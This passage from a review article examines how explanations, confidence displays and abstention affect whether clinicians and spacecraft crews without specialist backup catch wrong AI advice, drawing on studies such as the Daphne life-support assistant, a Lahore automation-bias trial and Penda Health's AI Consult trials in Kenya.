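| Influential inputs | The breathing rate mattered most. She can measure it again. | The loss of speech mattered most. The officer already knows that it is real. |
| Similar cases | Other children with these signs had pneumonia. She cannot examine them. | Other patients with these signs had clots. This patient may be different. |
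| Contrastive explanation | "Home care if breathing were slower." Her count settles whether it is. | "No drug if a scan showed bleeding." The ship has no scanner. |

An explanation helps users catch wrong advice when it directs them to something they can observe that would look different if the advice were wrong. This is why the same form of explanation is useful in one column and useless in the other. Even the health worker's check is only partial. She can count breaths and discover that the app had the wrong breathing rate, but the app may still misdiagnose a child whose rate it measured correctly.

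*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that clinicians with few resources need explanations more, because they cannot check an AI's output with further tests or a specialist's opinion as clinicians in well-equipped hospitals can. It cites studies in which clinicians accepted AI results more readily and viewed them more favourably when they could understand them. This is weak evidence that explanations improve safety, because people in other experiments also accepted more of the wrong advice when it came with an explanation. The need in poorly equipped settings is real, but that does not mean an explanation can replace a missing test.

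The case for explanations is more convincing when the user knows something that the tool does not. If the tool's explanation includes "no recent injury" but the officer remembers that the crewmate hit his head the day before, the officer has good reason to suspect a bleed, even without any instrument. In the Kenyan clinics, a list of the facts behind the tool's advice could similarly expose gaps in the clinical officer's notes. Designers can provide such a list easily, and users need little medical knowledge to correct it, although they must still recognise that the missing fact matters.

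When a user can neither verify the answer nor add a missing fact, it seems unfair to judge them by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. In the rare cases when the AI is wrong, the usual definition counts following it as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would judge the person by whether the AI was expected to do better, given what was known at the time. That standard suits a crew choosing a default response to advice it cannot check. However, a user could meet it by always obeying a good tool, so it does not measure whether explanations help anyone notice mistakes.

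### Evidence and asserted reasons

A tool can state its reasons, or it can show the documents behind them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use both when they check factual claims. Each of 208 online participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system based on the language model Qwen2.5 called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

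One group of participants read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window, and the researchers asked them to treat these as reasonably reliable.

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
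| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

All three groups used the AI's right verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones. There were no statistically significant differences between the groups in how often they used the verdicts. But people who had an explanation read less of the evidence, so the explanation partly replaced the documents without measurably improving their choices. Across all groups, participants reported basing 68% of their decisions on the evidence, more than on any other source. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less.

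Warren and colleagues gave everyone evidence, so their experiment cannot show whether evidence prevents over-reliance. It does show that people will open evidence when it is close at hand. In earlier research on AI answers with links to outside sources, people opened the links only 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened the evidence more often in their experiment because the documents were beside the verdict, which fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy.

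For a crew or clinic without a connection, this suggests storing the relevant guidelines on the device and opening them at the passage the tool relied on, so the user can check whether the tool misread it. However, because the tool chose the documents, they are not a fully independent check and may leave out a guideline that contradicts the tool's advice. Documents also describe patients in general, so a user can look up the correct dose for pneumonia in a manual but can't use it to confirm that a particular child has pneumonia.

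Users also have to judge whether the evidence is sound. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants then treated numbers and statistics as a sign of quality. The experiment also differed from a remote emergency because participants who doubted a verdict could choose to do more research. A user far from help may have to act immediately on the advice or on their own judgement.

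### Does the explanation reflect what the model did?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output. Suppose an app displays a child's fast breathing as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis, but the diagnosis actually depended on the brightness of the photograph. The explanation is unfaithful, even if the child is breathing fast and has pneumonia.

Faithfulness is especially uncertain when a language model explains itself in words. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, which does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers instructed the model to explain why its verdict was correct by citing or summarising the evidence, and the explanations supported the verdict whether it was right or wrong. Such explanations can be useful as summaries,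 but they are not reliable records of how the model decided.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. If a tool draws a valid route through a maze, the user doesn't need to know how the tool found it. A printout of the thousands of numbers in a large model is perfectly faithful but useless as an explanation. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help users learn a model's strengths and weaknesses over time. Such learning matters for a crew that will use the same tool for two or three years, especially if the crew later finds out which advice was right.

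Faithfulness matters more when users cannot verify the answer and must judge the tool by its reasoning. A faithful explanation could reveal that a model is using an irrelevant feature, as the heatmaps in Jabbour's study did, but that study also shows that users may not recognise the problem even when they see it. An unfaithful explanation would be worse, because it could give a plausible medical reason instead and so hide the problem from the user.

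Explanations may be least dependable when users most need them. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) tested several common methods for ranking the inputs that influenced a model. They measured the uncertainty that arises when a model has seen too few similar examples, which can be estimated by training many versions of the model and comparing their predictions. They also altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the ranking stayed the same.

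Mikriukov and colleagues found that the rankings were less stable and less faithful where the model was more uncertain. They worsened slightly from low to medium uncertainty and much more at high uncertainty. The pattern appeared in four tabular datasets, on wine, beans, rice and proteins, and an experiment with photographs of tomato leaves supported it. The researchers tested fairly small classification models and no language models, so the result may not carry over to written reasons.

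If it does carry over, remote users have particular reason to worry. Medical models learn mostly from patients on Earth, often in well-equipped hospitals. An astronaut whose body has adapted to weightlessness, or a child in a region that contributed no training data, may be the kind of patient the model is uncertain about. The user would then get the least reliable advice and the least reliable explanation together. Mikriukov and colleagues propose using more computation on explanations for uncertain cases, or not producing them when computation is limited. A designer could also warn the user that the explanation may be unreliable.

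### Experiments with a spacecraft assistant

The research closest to spaceflight concerns machinery instead of medicine. Daphne is an assistant developed at Texas A&M University to help crews detect, diagnose and repair faults in a spacecraft's life-support system. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it monitors measurements such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range, and provides information and procedures for fixing the problem. These faults are often easier to verify than a medical diagnosis, because a crew member can see whether a repair brings the measurement back to normal.

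*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan et al., 2022) describes a test in a virtual model of HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews carry out simulated missions. Twelve graduate students with varying knowledge of aerospace engineering each dealt with five faults with Daphne and five without. With Daphne, they resolved more faults in less time and reported a lower workload. Because the test only compared having the assistant with not having it, the results don't show whether its explanations helped.

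*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of sessions with and without explanations. One reason for the comparison was that explanations might make a crew more likely to follow the AI's recommendations. That is a sensible aim if crews reject good advice, but it differs from helping them reject bad advice.

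*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 30 people in three groups. Each group used a different version of Daphne, with high, medium or low accuracy, and every participant completed one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, participants performed better, as measured by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken. They also trusted Daphne more, felt more confident and reported a better understanding of the situation.

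Daphne's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. If that finding holds, it suggests poor calibration, because explanations raised trust while the tool's reliability did not. But with only about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. The study's abstract gives no effect sizes and does not separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, so the better performance may mean that participants caught more of Daphne's mistakes, or only that they accepted more of its good advice.

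In the latest experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) compared two levels of explanation. The basic version described in words how likely each diagnosis was, and the advanced version gave numbers and detailed justifications. Participants used both on simulated faults with high or low diagnostic uncertainty. They performed worse when uncertainty was high, but the advanced version was particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. The abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement.

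Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict this result, since a detailed explanation saves more work on a difficult problem. But it seems to conflict with the finding that explanations become less reliable as a model becomes less certain. Both can be true if the uncertainty in the Daphne scenarios came mainly from several faults producing similar readings, because a tool can describe that ambiguity accurately and help the user work through the options. If a fault is unlike anything in the tool's data, however, even a detailed justification could be wrong. The advanced version also differed from the basic one in both its numbers and its justifications, so the benefit may have come from either or both.

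The Texas A&M team later tested Daphne in the real HERA habitat, on four 45-day missions with a total of 16 people similar to astronauts. This is much closer to a remote setting than a university laboratory is, although help was available outside the habitat in a real emergency. Experienced crews might gain less from Daphne than students do, because they can diagnose more faults without it, but they might gain more from its explanations, because they know enough to recognise a bad one. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare how the two groups respond to right advice and how they respond to wrong advice.

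Another approach is to help the crew obtain the missing evidence. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype that sends a crew member or a robot to take a specific measurement when a diagnosis is unresolved. It then revises its list of possible causes and leaves the crew to authorise any response. In one scenario, a mobile robot takes readings in an area that may be dangerous to enter. In the other, it inspects a physical connection that the ship's sensors do not cover. The crew would still need to see the new readings directly, since software that has misdiagnosed the fault could also misinterpret the robot's camera images. The developers have shown only that the parts work together, and have not yet measured whether people diagnose faults more accurately with the system.

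## How should uncertainty be shown, and when should the tool withhold an answer?

If the medical officer near Mars cannot check a diagnosis and the explanation doesn't help, knowing how likely the diagnosis is to be right is still useful. The officer could follow the advice when that probability is high and use their own plan when it is low. For this to work, the stated probability must be accurate and higher for right advice than for wrong advice, and the officer must understand it. A tool can also abstain, or withhold an answer, when its confidence or its input is inadequate.

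### What a stated confidence tells the user

Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right. To measure this, testers run the tool on cases with known answers, group the outputs by stated confidence and compare each group with its success rate. An invented test of 200 diagnoses might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Success rate | Gap |
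|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by group size, is 10.5 points. Researchers call this weighted average the expected calibration error. The tool in the example is most overconfident in the outputs that users are most likely to follow. Testers need many cases per group, because with only ten outputs marked 80%, even a perfectly calibrated tool has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right.

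A calibrated tool may still fail to separate right advice from wrong. Suppose that two tools are each right in 90% of cases. One marks every output as 90% likely to be right. The other marks four-fifths of its outputs 97% and the rest 62%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If an officer working alone loses 30 units per case on average, and following wrong advice does 400 units of harm, the officer should follow advice only when it is more than 92.5% likely to be right. With the first tool, the officer would ignore all the advice and still lose 30 units per case. With the second, the officer would follow the outputs marked 97% and work alone on the others, losing an average of 15.6. If the cases marked 62% are also hard for the officer, who gets only half of them right, the average loss rises to 19.6, still well below 30.

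One measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports calibration and separation for a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The model assigned its own actions an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of its choices were right. When the researchers asked it to state a probability for each candidate piece instead, the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15, but separation was still only 0.65.

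Vaguer instructions made the models both less accurate and less certain. But when the set contained pieces that were easy to confuse, the models' stated uncertainty barely changed, even though their error rate rose from 19% to 50%. If diagnostic tools have the same weakness, their confidence will be least informative for conditions that look alike, such as a clot and a bleed.

### Why a hospital's figures mislead in a village

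Calibration also depends on the base rate, which is how common a condition is among the cases the tool sees. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the condition and clears 90% of those who do not. For 1,000 patients in each place, the results would be:

| | Hospital, base rate 20% | Village clinic, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
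| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Negative results that are right | 720 of 740 (97%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |

The test is right for 90% of patients in both places, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that a positive result is less reliable in the village. A display tuned in the hospital would show the village health worker a 69% chance that a flagged child is ill, when the real chance is about 16%. If she sent every flagged child to hospital, 98 families would make an unnecessary journey for every 18 whose child needed care. A negative result, though, is more reliable in the village than in the hospital.

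A tool can correct for this if it has the local base rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by 9, the sensitivity (90%) divided by the false-alarm rate (10%). In the hospital, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. In the village, they rise from about 0.02 to 0.18, a probability of 16%.

The local base rate can be hard to estimate. A village clinic that sees 1,000 patients would have only about 20 with the condition. A crew of four has almost no history, so designers would have to estimate from earlier astronauts and people on Earth. Sensitivity may also change outside a hospital, because hospital patients are often sicker and their illness is easier to detect.

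The University of California, San Francisco, plans to test displays that update a patient's probability of disease in this way, with or without a 95% interval. According to Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, the participants will be clinicians at US academic institutions, and recruitment has not begun. Some cases will include misleading AI output, so the trial could show whether these displays help clinicians reject bad advice, but it will not show whether they help when the base rate is uncertain.

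### Percentages, frequencies, colours and sets

Suppose that the tool gives the crewmate who cannot speak a 60% chance of a clot, 25% of a bleed, 10% of a migraine and 5% of a seizure. Designers could display this in at least five ways:

| Format | What the officer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Probably a clot" | How probable |
| Percentage | "Clot: 60%" | Which patients the figure comes from |
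| Frequency | "Of 100 patients like this, 60 had a clot" | Whether this patient really is like them |
| Colour | An orange light | Where orange starts and ends |
| Set of possible answers | "Clot or bleed" | Which is more likely |

User studies give some support for showing confidence as a percentage. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for a person with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, then with one of six additional aids. The 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate, while their trust in the tool hardly changed. However, the display showed both the AI's confidence and the participant's own, so either may have helped. Participants did need help judging the AI's suggestions. With the suggestion alone, they changed to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 cases where they had first answered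 correctly and the AI was wrong. They had no patient in front of them and no time pressure, so the setting was very different from a remote clinic.

A confidence percentage helps less when people struggle with the same cases as the AI. In an earlier experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe, users accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations than the low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they could not solve the low-confidence cases either. The latest Daphne experiment had a better result for numbers, but it combined them with detailed justifications.

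Base rates are easier to understand as counts than as percentages. In a 1998 experiment, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians problems like the one about the village clinic. The physicians answered correctly 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% when it used counts of patients. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement across many studies, from 4% to 24%. Most people still got the answer wrong even with counts, so the tool should do the calculation and display the result, such as "16 of 100 flagged children here have this condition".

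Colours are quick to read, which matters in an emergency, but they need a fixed meaning. In the Lahore trial described below, a red light means the advice is doubtful. In the Kenyan clinics, a red alert means the tool has found a serious problem with the clinician's plan. A health worker who moved between the two would have to learn the opposite response to red. Colours also hide the difference between a case just above a threshold and one far above it, and some users cannot tell red from green.

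Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers with a mathematical guarantee that the list contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Designers start with past cases that have known diagnoses and were not used to train the model. For each case, they record the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. For a 90% rate with 99 cases, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 15%, the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For the crewmate, it would list a clot and a bleed.

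The method guarantees that the list for a new patient will include the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces longer lists. But the guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the past cases, which is doubtful for an astronaut, or for a villager if the past cases came from a city hospital. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If rare conditions make up a tenth of cases, the lists could include the right diagnosis for just over 94% of common conditions and only 50% of rare ones.

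User studies of these sets have mostly used everyday images. Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 600 online participants label pictures with different kinds of AI help. On easy pictures, sets helped people no more than the AI's single best answer did, and sometimes less. Sets were more useful on pictures unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were short. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which vary in length, than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. Participants in both studies could check the list against the picture, but the medical officer cannot see whether the crewmate has a clot or a bleed. For the officer, the main benefit of the list is the warning that a bleed is still possible.

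### How people read hedged and confident wording

When language models express doubt, they usually do so in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models seldom hedge, and an older study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that expressing doubt in words can change users' trust, reliance and performance, so the wording is part of the tool's design even if nobody chose it deliberately.

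Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether models' wording matched their accuracy. They told three models to express certainty or doubt in each answer to multiple-choice questions, then measured accuracy at each level of expressed certainty. Of the answers worded with near-absolute certainty, GPT-4o got 15% wrong, the larger of two Llama 3.1 models 39%, and the smaller one 49%. For both Llama models, confident answers were about as accurate as hedged ones, so the wording did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

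Rathi and colleagues also showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants were more likely to rely on the answer when a hedge was in Japanese than when the same hedge was in English, probably because hedges are more common in Japanese. A designer who tests a phrase in English therefore cannot assume it will have the same effect in Hindi or Swahili. People also tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatically confident ones, so leaving out any mention of confidence also affects reliance.

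Hedging can help people answer medical questions more accurately. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

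Where a tool expresses doubt matters more than how often it does so. Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people judge recorded moves from the puzzle task. Most could not see which piece the AI had chosen and, like a remote user, had to rely on what the tool reported. Participants who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

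But in that condition the researchers had placed the hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which distinguished right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, participants followed the hedges but did not make better decisions. The researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. A designer should therefore measure how well the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones before showing users a warning based on it.

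### A traffic light for wrong advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, that randomly assigned 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without a confidence signal. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained a clinically significant error included on purpose. The trial followed *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which tested in 2025 whether wrong advice harms AI-trained physicians' diagnoses.

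When physicians in the treatment group opened the AI panel, they first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it were a score and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. The score was the average confidence rating from three models of different families, listed in the registered design on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the score was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. The control group saw only the recommendations.

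Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to the registration details on Syfrah (2026), the final diagnosis counted most toward the score, but physicians also earned points for plausible alternatives, for findings for and against each one, and for suitable next steps. The difference therefore does not mean that 7.6% more diagnoses were right.

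It is encouraging that the signal improved physicians' reasoning when half the advice was wrong, but that high error rate also exaggerates the benefit in ordinary use. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. With a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten, the same effect would add only about 1.5 points on average. Even that gain might disappear if the light also made physicians reject some good advice, and we cannot tell from their overall score whether it did. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure, the score and the light, because the treatment group saw all three.

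The setting was also easier than a remote one. The physicians had at least ten hours of training in using language models. They worked through written cases with laboratory results in a supervised session of about 75 minutes, and could use conventional reference sources. A health worker with less training might notice the red light just as readily but have no better diagnosis of their own.

### When the three models share an error

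The traffic light depends on at least one model detecting the mistake. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90% and the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is 87%, so the light is red. If the third model makes the same error and also gives 95%, the light is orange. If all three give 100%, the physician sees a green light for the wrong recommendation.

Different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority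 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent information such a group provides. If n judges have errors with an average correlation r, the group is worth roughly this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

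In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong in nearly 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated. The task was not medical and the models were newer than those in Lahore, so the exact figures may not carry over.

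Another weakness of the Lahore signal is that GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, so one rating came from a model likely to repeat its own mistakes. The researchers had also inserted the errors, and the rating models may have found these easier to spot than the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. A better test would collect ChatGPT's natural errors and count how many turn the light red.

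Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find the mistakes that models share. They also found that combining leading models with smaller, openly available ones provided more independent information, because the two kinds shared few errors. On one of their two datasets, however, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% versus 93.3%).

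### Can the signal run offline?

The Lahore team generated the recommendations in advance, which was possible because everyone saw the same six cases. A ship's medic with a new patient would need the advice and the ratings on the spot. The three rating models normally run on their companies' servers, so this version of the signal would not work without a connection.

A designer could instead use smaller models stored on board, but these may be much weaker. The five small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested individually were right 66% of the time on the task where the leading models reached 92%. On Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark of diagnostic safety, 20 models scored from 73.5 down to −116.6. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest and did worse than a rule of referring every patient. It is an older model, and a ship or a well-equipped clinic could run something larger, but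 designers need to measure the accuracy and confidence of the version that will be on board.

Some parts of a confidence display work easily offline. A device can store benchmark results, the local base rate and the cutoff for conformal prediction. It can also run one model several times on the same case and measure how much the answers vary. This takes more computing time and battery power, and it will not reveal an error the model makes every time. A crew with a working but delayed link could request ratings from larger models on Earth when the patient can wait.

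### When the tool gives no answer

Withholding an answer protects users only if they have a better option. Google learned this when it introduced an AI system in Thai clinics to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of the clinics in 2018 and 2019. The nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the images, which the system graded within minutes. Before that, patients could wait weeks for a specialist to review their photographs.

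The system rejected images that were too unclear to grade reliably. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because many clinics had no room that staff could darken. The study's rules required nurses to refer patients whose images were rejected to an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for somebody with healthy eyes. Some nurses believed they could read images the system had rejected, and some discouraged patients from taking part. Slow connections also caused delays. Google later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

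This evidence is older and concerns one system. In a later study at nine Thai primary-care sites, published in 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found the system about as accurate as retina specialists at detecting sight-threatening disease. The problem with rejections involved the whole service, including the lighting, the referral rules and the distance to a hospital. The Thai clinics had an advantage over a ship because there were specialists to refer patients to, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for patients to reach one.

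A tool that abstains should also tell the user why. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, reviewed 92 papers and found that researchers mostly study uncertainty from data, models, explanations and people separately. The user, however, receives a single message, and "unable to give a result" could have several causes:

| Cause | Example | What the user should do |
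|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the input | The photograph is blurred | Improve the lighting and take it again |
| Unfamiliar case | The tool has no data on patients who have lived in weightlessness for months | Stop repeating the scan; use the agreed fallback plan or ask a person |
| Faulty sensor | The oxygen sensor reads far too low | Compare it with another instrument or examine the patient |
| Lost connection | The image never reached the server | Use an offline tool or paper guideline, or send it later if the patient can wait |

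Many of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh said they would run the app again, but this wastes time when the case is unfamiliar. If the sensor is faulty, the same wrong number comes back, which may even reassure the user.

The tool may not abstain when a sensor is faulty. If the false reading is plausible for a sick patient, the model can produce a confident diagnosis from it. The model can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar cases, so its own probability can't be relied on to catch either problem. The device needs separate checks, such as comparing two sensors or comparing the patient's data with the cases used to develop the tool.

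The confidence a tool needs before it gives an answer should depend on the user as well as the tool. For the irreversible drug, the threshold is 92.5% for the officer but 85% for the less trained crewmate who takes over if the officer falls ill. If the tool's calibrated confidence in a recommendation is 88%, it should therefore withhold the recommendation from the officer but give it to the crewmate.

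A tool that declines to recommend the drug could still list a clot and a bleed as possible causes and give the steps that are safe for both. It could also ask for missing information. "Has he hit his head recently?" might be more useful to the crewmate than either a diagnosis marked 60% or no answer. Models seldom ask such questions unprompted. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that models asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model, even though vague instructions often led to mistakes.

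## What have trials in clinics with few physicians found?

Most experiments on explanations and confidence displays use written cases or online tasks, so a bad choice harms no patient. At Penda Health in Kenya, clinical officers use AI advice while treating their own patients. Researchers have studied the results twice, and a team in Nigeria has tested a similar tool with health workers who have less clinical authority. A trial in Lahore used written cases but deliberately included wrong advice, to test how participants responded to it, which the clinic studies could hardly observe.

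### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks a clinical officer's work during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

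The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the main complaint, the tests or the diagnosis, the software sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, along with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of suitable responses. The model returns a colour, the reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message. Red means a serious safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge the message before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged.

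NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one visit in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate in a yellow message, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. One success doesn't show how often the tool helps, and Njeri finds its advice useful only about half the time. But she could check this warning herself by listening to the boy's heart. A health worker in an isolated post could do the same check, though perhaps not make the same referral.

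Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda first considered running the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Responses also slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda chose a fast model over slower ones that might reason better, because even good advice is of little use after the patient has left the room. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

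### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits by clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history than those without it, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. This is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

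Patients reported a smaller difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

The physicians on the panel could judge only what the clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who always asked about allergies but seldom recorded the answer would seem to improve as soon as the tool reminded them. This may partly explain why the largest improvement was in history-taking. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

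The same ratings show how much a clinician can learn from the colours. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, according to the tool's final colour for that part of the visit:

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

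Red did mark the riskier visits for diagnosis and treatment, but for tests the colours made no significant difference. The physicians also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the tool rated green (no concerns) for treatment, so a lone health worker who took green as confirmation that the plan was right would often be mistaken.

### Did patients do better?

In a 2026 trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in collected the outcomes by phone.

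Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

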